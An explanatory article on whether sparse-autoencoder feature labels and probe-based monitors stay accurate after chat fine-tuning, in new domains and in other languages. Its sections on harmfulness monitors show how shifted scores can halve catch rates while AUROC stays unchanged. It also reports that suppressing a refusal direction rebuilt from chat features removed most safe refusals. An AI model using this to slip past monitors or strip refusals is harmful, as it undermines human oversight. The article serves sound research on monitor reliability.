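# Do feature meanings survive fine-tuning, new domains and other languages?

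## What does it mean for a feature to keep its meaning?

Interpretability researchers study how a language model arrives at its output by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Much of their work is finding patterns in those numbers that track something a person can name, such as a legal citation, the French language or a request for help with a crime. They label each pattern with that name, then use the labelled patterns to study models, alter their behaviour and build monitors that flag dangerous requests or deceptive answers while a model is in use.

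A feature's name is usually based on one version of one model and one collection of text. Developers then train the model further, and users bring new subjects, long conversations and other languages. The name stays the same, but it may no longer be right. "Losing its meaning" can refer to several things, and a test for one can easily miss another.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model that researchers still use for experiments, every activation has 768 numbers. Munigety (2026) points out in *From Correlation to Cause* that recording activations is trivial. Correlating them with categories of meaning is harder but often possible. Nobody can reliably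 read them the way one reads a sentence.

A single number in the list seldom has one clear meaning, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. A common way to find one for harmfulness is to average the activations for a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first. If d is such a direction, scaled to length 1, and x is an activation, the score of x along d is

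s = d · x

The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. The usual kind is linear. It computes w · x + b from the activations x, with weights w and offset b learned from labelled examples, and gives a positive answer when the result exceeds a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses that information.

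### Sparse autoencoders

Somebody has to choose the concept before training a probe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a widely used set for Google's Gemma 2 models, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended it to Gemma 3. Both give the same two formulas. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values, and the decoder turns these values back into an approximate activation x̂:

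f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. Multiplying it by x and adding the offset b_enc yields a provisional value z for every feature in the dictionary. The function σ then decides which features fire. In these SAEs it is a JumpReLU, which leaves z as it is above a threshold θ and sets it to zero below:

σ(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

The SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature during training. The decoder multiplies the direction of each feature that fired (a column of W_dec) by the feature's value, then adds up the results. A feature therefore consists of a rule for when it fires, set by the encoder and the threshold, and a direction it contributes, set by the decoder. These two parts start out aligned, but training can make them diverge.

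Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that fire)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds a penalty of λ for every active feature, which keeps the number of active features low. Neither term refers to concepts that people recognise. McDougall and colleagues therefore call the entries of the dictionary "latents", to distinguish them from any concepts the model itself may represent. A feature is a useful approximation to one model's activations on one mixture of text, and the SAE does not adjust when the model changes afterwards.

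### How a label is made

Gemma Scope alone contains more than 30 million features, far too many for people to inspect, so language models write the labels. The practice dates from 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 (single units of the model, not learned directions).

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure for labelling SAE features. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the tokens on which it fired, and noted how strongly. They then asked a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe concisely what the passages had in common, and used its answer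 as the label. To grade the label, they gave it to a language model with fresh passages and asked which passages would activate the feature. Labelling a million features this way would cost about 200 dollars. The labels are short phrases, such as "Olympic athletes", "political leaders" and "diseases and conditions" on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features.

A feature's label depends on which passages are used to write it. Many pipelines rely mainly on the texts that activate the feature most. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels are concise and specific but fit poorly where the feature fires weakly. Labels based on passages from the whole range of strengths cover more cases but are sometimes too vague to be useful. Newer methods combine both kinds of passage. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each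 quarter of the range. It then tests the label on random passages where the feature was inactive and on harder ones where a similar feature fired.

The evidence for every label is a finite set of texts from a particular source, and changing the source can matter a good deal. In one large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired on the sample that Paulo and colleagues used for labelling, compared with 1% on a collection closer to the SAE's own training data. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found in 2021 that the same direction in the BERT language model could receive different descriptions from different datasets.

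A label's grade also depends on the sample of texts used to test it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) graded labels for about 250 features in each of two models, varying the source of the texts and the random draw from it. On three of the four measures, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance, or less. Average grades hardly changed, which had hidden the problem. Some disagreement between sources is legitimate, since a feature for programming terms should do better on code than on Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor between two general collections of web text, which specialisation does little to explain.

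A wrong label can also get a high grade. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". A grader who looks at the strongest examples and a few random passages will almost never see "2001", so the label gets full marks. Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of OpenAI's best-graded labels by writing new sentences to fit each one. The neurons fired on 64% of the cases that fitted their labels, and only half of the cases they fired on fitted the label. Neurons tend to be harder to describe than SAE features, but this weakness in the grading is not limited to neurons.

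No ground truth exists to settle such disputes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that language models both write the labels and grade them, so their errors may go unnoticed. They use agreement among several independently written labels in place of ground truth, and they bring back a human judge. It seems safest, then, to treat a label as a hypothesis about how a feature behaves on texts like those somebody examined. Karne (2026) reaches a similar view in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, after finding that features whose labels are accurate on English text often fail to fire on the same content in Serbian.

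### Five kinds of failure

Suppose a feature is labeled "harmful requests", and a monitor built on it starts missing some of those requests. At least five different things could be wrong, and each needs its own measurement.

| Failure | What is different | Measurement that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction moves | The vector that separates texts with the concept from texts without it | Derive the direction again from new examples; take the cosine similarity of the old and new directions |
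| The feature fires on different inputs | The set of texts that activate it | Run matched texts before and after; count the firings lost and gained |
| The scores shift | The level of the scores, though perhaps not their order | Catch rate and false-alarm rate at the old threshold |
| The label was too broad from the start | Nothing has changed; the label never fitted | In the original model, test the feature on new texts that should activate it |
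| The effect on behaviour changes | What the model does when the feature is stronger or absent | Steer with the feature, or remove it, before and after |

Several of these can occur together. A single round of fine-tuning might rotate a direction slightly, lower the scores and stop a few features from activating. It is still useful to tell them apart because they need different fixes. A new threshold may be enough to correct a shifted score, while an overbroad label calls for a new label or a different feature.

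### When the direction moves

If a feature's new direction points from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones, a distance m away, then the gap between the averages along the old direction is m times the cosine similarity of the two directions. The old direction retains 90% of the gap at a similarity of 0.9 and half at 0.5. Whether half is enough depends on how widely the scores scatter around their averages, so cosine similarity is best read together with a test of how well the old direction still separates the two groups. It also needs a baseline from different samples of the same kind of text, because directions computed from those will not match perfectly either.

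### When the feature fires on different inputs

Cosine similarity is much less informative when researchers apply it to whole activations. Take an activation with only two numbers, and a feature whose value is the second number and whose threshold is 0.8. Before fine-tuning, some text produces the activation (10, 1). The second number exceeds 0.8 and the feature fires. After fine-tuning the same text produces (10, 0.5). The cosine similarity of the two activations is

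(10 × 10 + 1 × 0.5) / (√101 × √100.25) = 100.5 / 100.62 ≈ 0.999

The feature no longer activates on the text, because 0.5 is below the threshold, even though the cosine shows almost no change. The large first number mostly determines the cosine, but the feature depends only on the small second number.

Something similar happens in real models. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a logical inference task and passed the activations from before and after through the same fixed SAE. At layer 22, the two sets of activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960, but their feature values had a similarity of 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874. This is good evidence that similar activations do not guarantee similar features. It is weaker evidence about labels, because the similarity of feature values also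 falls when the right features fire at different strengths.

For labels the more direct measurement is to count. Chopra calls it a "flip" when a feature goes from firing to not firing, or the reverse, on the same token. Karne uses a miss rate. It starts from pairs of a feature and a text where the feature should fire, and gives the share in which the feature stays silent on another version of the text:

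miss rate = (pairs in which the feature does not fire on the new version) / (all pairs)

A miss rate counts only lost firings. A feature that kept all its old firings but also began to fire on unrelated texts would still have a miss rate of zero, so a full comparison has to count new firings too.

### When the scores shift

Researchers mostly report the quality of a monitor as its AUROC. This is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

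AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a positive example and S⁻ that of a negative one. The formula contains no threshold. It describes how well the monitor ranks examples against one another. A monitor in use has to do something else, namely decide on each input as it arrives, and for that it compares the score with a fixed number.

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with mean 4 for harmful requests and mean 1 for harmless ones, both with standard deviation 1. The operator sets the threshold at 2.5, halfway between the means. This is 1.5 standard deviations from each mean, so the monitor catches 93% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 7% of harmless ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC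 is 0.983.

Suppose an update to the model lowers every score by 1.5. The means become 2.5 and −0.5, so the difference between them is still 3 and the AUROC is still 0.983. But the old threshold now equals the harmful mean, so the monitor catches only 50% of harmful requests. The false alarm rate drops from 7% to about 0.1%, and an operator who watched only the number of alarms might well conclude that the monitor had improved.

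| | Before | After the shift | After the shift, threshold moved to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Harmful requests caught | 93% | 50% | 93% |
| False alarms | 7% | 0.1% | 7% |

No information was lost in this case, so lowering the threshold to 1.0 repairs the monitor completely. If only the harmful scores had fallen by 1.5, the catch rate would also have dropped to 50%, but the AUROC would have fallen to 0.86. A new threshold could then trade missed requests against false alarms, but it could not restore both rates to their original levels. Measuring both the AUROC and the catch rate distinguishes the two cases.

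Setting a new threshold takes fresh data. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. Those cases don't show how much harm the monitor will catch.

Thresholds can fail even when the model stays the same. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent meets malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed beforehand to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe action. Two monitors with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample was small, just under the 40 unsafe cases that Gao had required in advance. The counting was also strict, since an alarm on any of ten attempts at a task counted against the whole task. A 5% chance of a false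 alarm per attempt grows to 40% over ten independent attempts. On two other benchmarks, the best monitors caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting, which is better but still less than most readers would expect from their AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935.

### When the label was too broad from the start

A feature's label can overstate what the feature responds to even before anyone modifies the model. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to ones known to activate it. To measure sensitivity, they showed a language model 15 activating passages, had the model write ten new ones of the same kind, and counted how many made the feature fire. They did not use the feature's label, so a badly worded label could not distort the result.

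Most features did well, but among 1,347 features with high grades for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves. This suggests that the failures were not mostly due to poor imitations. Tian and colleagues had first excluded rare features and those that needed long passages to fire, and the share that failed could be different among these.

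One known cause is feature absorption. SAE training penalizes every active feature, so when a specific feature for algebra fires, training encourages the general feature for mathematics to stay off. The general feature then has gaps that its strongest examples do not show. Kim and colleagues attribute this kind of fault to the SAE and distinguish it from faults of the labelling model, which may miss a shared topic or spelling pattern. The distinction matters in practice because rewriting a description can fix a labelling error but not gaps in when the feature fires.

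Sensitivity in the original model is also the baseline for every later comparison. If a feature already missed 30% of relevant texts when it was labeled, a 30% miss rate after fine-tuning does not indicate a change.

### When the effect on behaviour changes

The remaining failure concerns a feature's effect on the model's output. Labels based on activating texts describe the feature's inputs, and its effect on the output may be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mostly on sentences about business competition. Amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. The input and output descriptions are both accurate, and together they suggest phrases such as "trade war".

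Gur-Arieh and colleagues use steering to test whether a label describes a feature's effect on the output. They amplify the feature while the model writes, do the same with two random features, and ask a judging model which of the three sets of texts matches the label. Labels based on the texts that activate a feature generally did worse on this test than labels based on the words it promotes, but better on tests of the input. Labels based on both did best overall. *From Input to Output* (2026) also tests descriptions against both input and output. It finds the gap between the two most troublesome in a model's middle layers, where neither the activating texts nor the words that a direction should favour in theory reliably predict its effect.

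A feature's effect on the output can also weaken when the text changes, even if the feature still fires as before. Munigety studied GPT-2 small on sentences that name two people and say that one gives something away, leaving the model to supply the other's name. Fifteen SAE features responded strongly to particular names, but their effects were modest even on the original prompts. Removing such a feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73, and the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with all fifteen removed. When Munigety tried unfamiliar content words, new names and reworded prompts, the features' effects weakened substantially, even where their firing patterns persisted.

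That result comes from one small model and one narrow task, and larger models may behave differently. But it shows why testing when a feature fires cannot replace testing how it affects the model's output. A monitor that only watches for harmful requests still works if the feature's effect weakens, as long as the feature keeps firing on the right texts. If an operator instead removes the feature to suppress a behaviour, that safeguard may stop working without any change in when the feature fires.

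## Do a base model's features still describe its chat version?

Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on example answers and usually also on ratings of the model's own answers. SAEs take a lot of compute to train, so many public ones exist only for the base model, including Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. People who want to study or monitor the chat model often use these SAEs along with their labels.

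A base model's SAE features still apply to its chat version only if the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations well and each feature fires on the kind of text its label describes. Researchers have measured reconstruction far more often than they have checked whether features match their labels.

### Putting a base model's SAE into a chat model

The first direct tests date from 2024. Interpretability researchers trained one SAE on a middle layer of a base model and another on the same layer of its chat version, then inserted each SAE into both models. Inserting an SAE means replacing the layer's activation x with the SAE's approximation x̂ and letting the rest of the model run on that. If the approximation lacks something the model needs, predictions of the next token get worse and the loss, which measures their error, goes up. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation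 in the activations the SAE captures:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. An SAE that always returned the average would score zero, and a negative score means the SAE does worse than that.

| Chat model | Loss without an SAE | Loss with its own SAE | Loss with the base model's SAE | Explained variance, own SAE | Explained variance, base model's SAE |
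|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79.1% | −1,499% |

In Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE did almost as well as the chat model's own. It preserved nearly 99% of what the layer contributes, measured against the loss of 10.37 when the layer's activations were set to zero. In Qwen, the base model's SAE explained 17 percentage points less of the variance than the chat model's own SAE but harmed the predictions less.

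SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma v1 2B clearly failed to transfer to the chat version, probably because the two versions' weights differ much more than those of other base and chat pairs. The problem did not recur in Gemma 2 2B. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that an SAE from the base version added 0.863 to the loss in the base version and 0.886 in the chat version. Transfer can also depend on depth. In Dream-7B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked words, *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that base SAEs transferred well at five layers but not at the deepest one tested.

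The figures in the table leave out a small group of activations, between 0.05% and 0.22% of the total, that are many times longer than the rest. Most of them occur at the marker that opens a text or at line breaks. The base models' SAEs reconstructed them so badly that including them cut the explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2% in Mistral and from 59.2% to −160% in Qwen. The researchers trained Mistral's base SAE on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens, which raised explained variance to 65.4%. The chat model's own SAE, trained on 800 million tokens, reached 69.4%. The researchers did not check whether the retrained SAE's features were still as interpretable. The extra training changes the encoder, so the old labels would need testing again.

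A dictionary can preserve a model's predictions without having learned meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with ones whose decoder directions stay frozen at random values. The frozen SAEs explained much less of the variance, at most 43% against 81% in one comparison, but kept the model's loss about as low. Low prediction loss after a transfer is therefore weak evidence that the feature labels still apply.

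### Six models at three depths

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the transfer test on a larger scale and then looked at which features fire. They compared the base and chat versions of six models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). They trained SAEs on each base model at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. Each was a TopK SAE with 65,536 features that kept the 100 largest feature values for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of using thresholds.

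The change of text increased the error more than the change of model did. Moving from web text to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Running the chat model on the same conversations added another 2 to 3%. The base-model SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. That comparison slightly favors the base-model SAEs, because they had four times as much training data. Galichin and colleagues put the overall loss at 7 to 9%.

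The change of text did about twice as much damage as the change of model. Anyone who compared a base model on web pages with a chat model on conversations, and attributed the whole difference to chat training, would greatly overstate the effect of that training. The Qwen models lost very little in any setting. Galichin and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen's base models had already seen a lot of conversation during pretraining.

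### How many features fire differently?

Galichin and colleagues argue that the small change chat training makes to activations does not fully explain the successful transfer. They ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of tokens kept across the six models was 13.0% in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers. They then calculated two ratios on these tokens alone.

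The explained ratio divides the SAE's error on the chat activation by the distance between the chat and base activations:

ER = mean ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / mean ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction from the base model's SAE is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE captured something about the chat model's activations that the base model's activations lacked.

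The intersection ratio counts features:

IR = (features that fire in both models) / (features that fire in at least one)

This ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 features fire in each model, a ratio of 0.5 means about 67 are the same, and 0.1 means about 18 are. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the base model's features remain useful for describing the chat model but fire on different occasions or at different strengths, which they call feature drift.

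The explained ratio is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the choice of tokens makes a low value likely. If two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of c, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − c) times their squared length. This is 20% of the squared length at the cut-off of 0.9, and more for every token that passed the filter. An SAE whose squared error is below 20% of the squared length will therefore score under 1 on all of these tokens. The ratio does show that similarity can't be the reason for good reconstruction on these tokens, though it may be most of the reason on the other 83 to 87%.

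### The missing control for noise

A more serious problem with the intersection ratio is that Galichin and colleagues do not report its value when activations are moved the same distance at random. Without that baseline, a ratio of 0.3 could mean that chat training reassigned most of the features, or that any change of that size would produce a similar ratio in a TopK SAE.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two largest values, and on some token feature A has the value 5.00, B has 2.01 and C has 2.00. A and B fire. A tiny disturbance then raises C to 2.02, so A and C fire instead. Of the three features that fired at least once, only A fired both times, so the intersection ratio is 0.33, even though the meanings of A, B and C haven't changed. With 100 features per token, many features usually have values close to the cut-off, and the ratio gives one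 that barely passes the cut-off the same weight as the strongest one.

Experiments on other questions suggest that this worry is justified. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied TopK SAEs with random noise built into their feature values. The overlap in selected features was 0.08 to 0.11 at the three highest noise levels and 0.29 at the lowest, compared with 0.07 expected by chance. Those values fall within or just below the range that Galichin and colleagues found between base and chat models. They show that the overlap can get this low without fine-tuning, but they can't serve as the missing baseline because ordinary SAEs don't have this added noise.

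Which features respond can also change within a single unchanged model. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant context, putting the request inside a format wrapper, or editing words and punctuation. They measured the effect on 27 SAEs from eight language models. Context and wrappers had a stronger recurring effect than small edits in all 27. The changes were also partly systematic. Mei and Ma picked features that had moved consistently on some variants of a prompt, and these moved in the same direction on unseen variants 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool. A feature that responds differently in a chat model may be reacting to context as it already did in the base model.

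A fairly easy control would be to shift each base activation in a random direction, as far as chat training moved it, and count the shared features again. If the overlap stayed much higher than 0.1 to 0.5, the drift would be specific to chat training. The ratio on the tokens that the filter left out would also be useful, because similar activations can still have quite different feature values, as Chopra found.

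### Which features go with refusal?

The case study in *Feature Drift* is about refusing harmful requests, a behaviour that chat training deliberately strengthens. Galichin and colleagues worked with layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at the last token before the answer. They also ranked all 65,536 features by how much more strongly they fired on the harmful instructions, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's.

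Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared in both rankings. Two random selections of 64 would share 0.06 features on average, so the rankings are related, but most of the features that best separate harmful from harmless requests in the chat model are not among the best in the base model. This overlap is the paper's most directly relevant number for anyone who chose features for a harmfulness monitor by their behaviour in the base model.

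However, the chat model received each instruction inside its usual chat template, with markers for the user's and the model's turns, while the base model received only the instruction and a line break. Format wrappers were among the changes that moved features most in Mei and Ma's experiments. Some of the disagreement between the rankings may therefore come from the format, but the experiment doesn't measure how much. Running the chat model without its template would have separated the effect of format from that of fine-tuning.

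Galichin and colleagues next asked whether the selected features could account for the refusal direction. They combined the decoder directions of the top features, with positive weights chosen to match the refusal direction as closely as possible:

| Number of features | Cosine with the refusal direction, features from the chat ranking | Cosine with the refusal direction, features from the base ranking |
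|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

A cosine of 0.51 means the combination accounts for about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Positive weights on these 64 features can't capture the other 74%.

The direction rebuilt from the 64 chat features only partly matched the original refusal direction, but it was enough to control refusals. When the researchers suppressed it, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as when they suppressed the original direction. Suppressing the direction rebuilt from base features only reduced the share to about 70%. On harmless prompts, strengthening the chat-feature direction produced refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the base-feature direction.

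This is good evidence that the features selected in the chat model have something to do with refusal, but weaker evidence that they acquired that role through drift. The weights were fitted to the refusal direction, so the combination was bound to have some of the same effect. Galichin and colleagues also give no labels for the 64 features and do not describe what made them fire in the base model. A feature for apologies might now fire earlier, on the harmful request instead of the apology that follows. Its effect would be much the same as before, but its label would no longer describe when it fires. Or a feature for dangerous chemicals might fire as it always did but have new effects, in which case its label would still be correct.

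### One dictionary for two models

An SAE trained on the base model has only the features it learned there, so it would have to use those to approximate any feature that chat training added, or leave the new feature in the reconstruction error. Training a second SAE on the chat model and comparing the two dictionaries entry by entry does not solve this problem, because SAE features depend partly on chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) documents features that fail to reappear when researchers retrain an SAE on the same model from a different random start.

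Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to get around this. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of both models on the same text and learns a single dictionary for them. Each feature has one value, which it calculates from both activations, but two decoder directions, one for each model:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ_base · x_base + eᵢ_chat · x_chat + bᵢ)

x̂_base = Σ fᵢ dᵢ_base + b_base

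x̂_chat = Σ fᵢ dᵢ_chat + b_chat

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The original version minimises the errors for both models plus a penalty on the strength of the features:

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ_base‖ + ‖dᵢ_chat‖)

If a feature helps rebuild only the chat model's activations, a base direction brings no benefit, and the penalty shrinks that direction's length to zero. Researchers therefore classify features by comparing the lengths of their base and chat directions. A feature counts as shared if the lengths are similar and as chat-only if the base direction's length is close to zero.

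A concept that exists in both models can end up as a chat-only feature, which complicates using these features to find out what chat training added. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why this can happen.

One reason is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has the value f, and its true contribution to the base model's activation is s for each unit of f. If the crosscoder gives it a base direction of length r, the error is f²(s − r)² and the penalty is λfr. Their sum is smallest at

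r = s − λ/(2f)

or at zero if this is negative. With λ/(2f) = 0.3, a feature that contributes 1.0 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model gets directions of length 0.7 and 0. It looks exclusive to the chat model, although it is present in the base model at a quarter of the strength.

The other reason, which Minder and colleagues call decoupling, is that the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If a concept has the value 4 in both models and its directions have length 1, a single shared feature adds 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same value together add 4 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 8. The rebuilt activations are also identical, so training does not favour the shared feature, even though it is the accurate description.

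### Spurious and genuine chat-only features

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders, each with 73,728 features, on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. One used the original penalty. The other used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts, on average 100 per token. BatchTopK puts no penalty on the length of directions, which removes the cause of shrinkage. It also favors one shared feature over two separate ones, because each active feature counts toward the fixed number.

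| Crosscoder | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |
| BatchTopK | 5 | 62,373 | 134 |

The remaining features fall between the categories. To check which chat-only features were genuine, the researchers measured how well each one's chat direction explained the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. They measured this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had rebuilt and the part it had missed. If a feature is truly absent from the base model, its direction should explain little of either part of that model's activations. Most of the 3,176 failed this test, and most of the 134 passed.

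The count of 134 chat-specific features depends on how strict the test is. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features from the BatchTopK crosscoder that leaned most towards the chat model, more of them passed than in the original crosscoder at every level of strictness. The same problems with the original penalty appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, in Llama 3.1 8B, and in a crosscoder that other researchers had trained.

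Many of the genuine features were easy to interpret. Some respond when the user states something false, asks about the model's own experiences, or leaves out information needed for the answer. Several concern refusal and are quite specific. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark expressing dislike of French people, and another does the reverse. When the researchers amplified the first feature while the model answered a question about making cheese, the model refused, citing complexity and safety. When they amplified the second, it lectured about stereotypes. Both times, the model then went on to talk about cheese.

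The features also accounted for much of the difference in behaviour. Minder and colleagues added chat-specific features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared its predictions with those of the real chat model. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features, the half most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions at the start of a response, while the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, ranking features by length did not help identify which ones mattered.

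*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports another distortion, in crosscoders trained on models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. Features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The likely cause is competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to respond to more things to be worth including. The researchers reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features for patterns shared by both models and reduced the penalty on those features. Most of the exclusive features then became interpretable and concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

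BatchTopK does not remove this bias toward shared features, so it can suppress false differences but also miss real ones. To address this, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) does something similar for models with narrow fine-tuning, where the differences are smaller and standard crosscoders miss many of them.

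### Does chat training add concepts or reuse old ones?

Galichin and colleagues hold that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of teaching the model new ones. The chat-only features do not necessarily contradict this, because a crosscoder classes a feature as chat-only if the base model does not express it on the same text, even if the base model uses the concept elsewhere. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text.

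Their data contain some examples of the latter. In the original crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of features, one base-only and one chat-only, that had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts. In those cases, the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but apply it to different text, which is almost exactly what Galichin and colleagues describe as feature drift. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation. When two simulated models shared a pool of concepts but seldom used them at the same time, the crosscoder represented those concepts with features exclusive to each model.

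A modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B lets a single feature fire at different times in the base and chat models. One feature fires in chat transcripts when the assistant refuses a request, and in the base model it fires on refusals in question-and-answer passages from web text. Another feature for refusals in chat corresponds to legal and medical disclaimers in the base model's text. A label such as "legal and medical disclaimers" would be accurate for the base model but quite misleading for the chat model, even though the concept isn't strictly new.

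Other evidence is harder to explain if the chat model only reuses the base model's features. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, applied a base SAE to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and could not interpret the features that had become most specific to chat. They mention several possible reasons, including interference from the chat template, an SAE with too little capacity, and too large a difference between the models. An SAE trained on the chat model did yield interpretable chat-specific features, as did one trained on the difference between the two models' activations, x_chat − x_base. Both yielded many more such features than the crosscoder had.

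The SAE trained on differences also explained the change in behaviour best, as its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the models' predictions and the crosscoder's closed 60%. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60%, so its dictionary missed much of what matters to the change. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, used the same approach and found features for role-play and for expressing uncertainty. They also found one that seems to suppress a behaviour. In a greeting that the chat model might continue by offering help with "any questions or concerns", amplifying this feature reduced the share of continuations with "or concerns" from 42% to 2%.

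These results show that a base dictionary leaves out things that matter in the chat model, but not that those things are new. The difference between two activations is large whether a new feature appears or an old one fires more strongly. Aranguri and colleagues themselves call the line between exclusive and shared features blurry.

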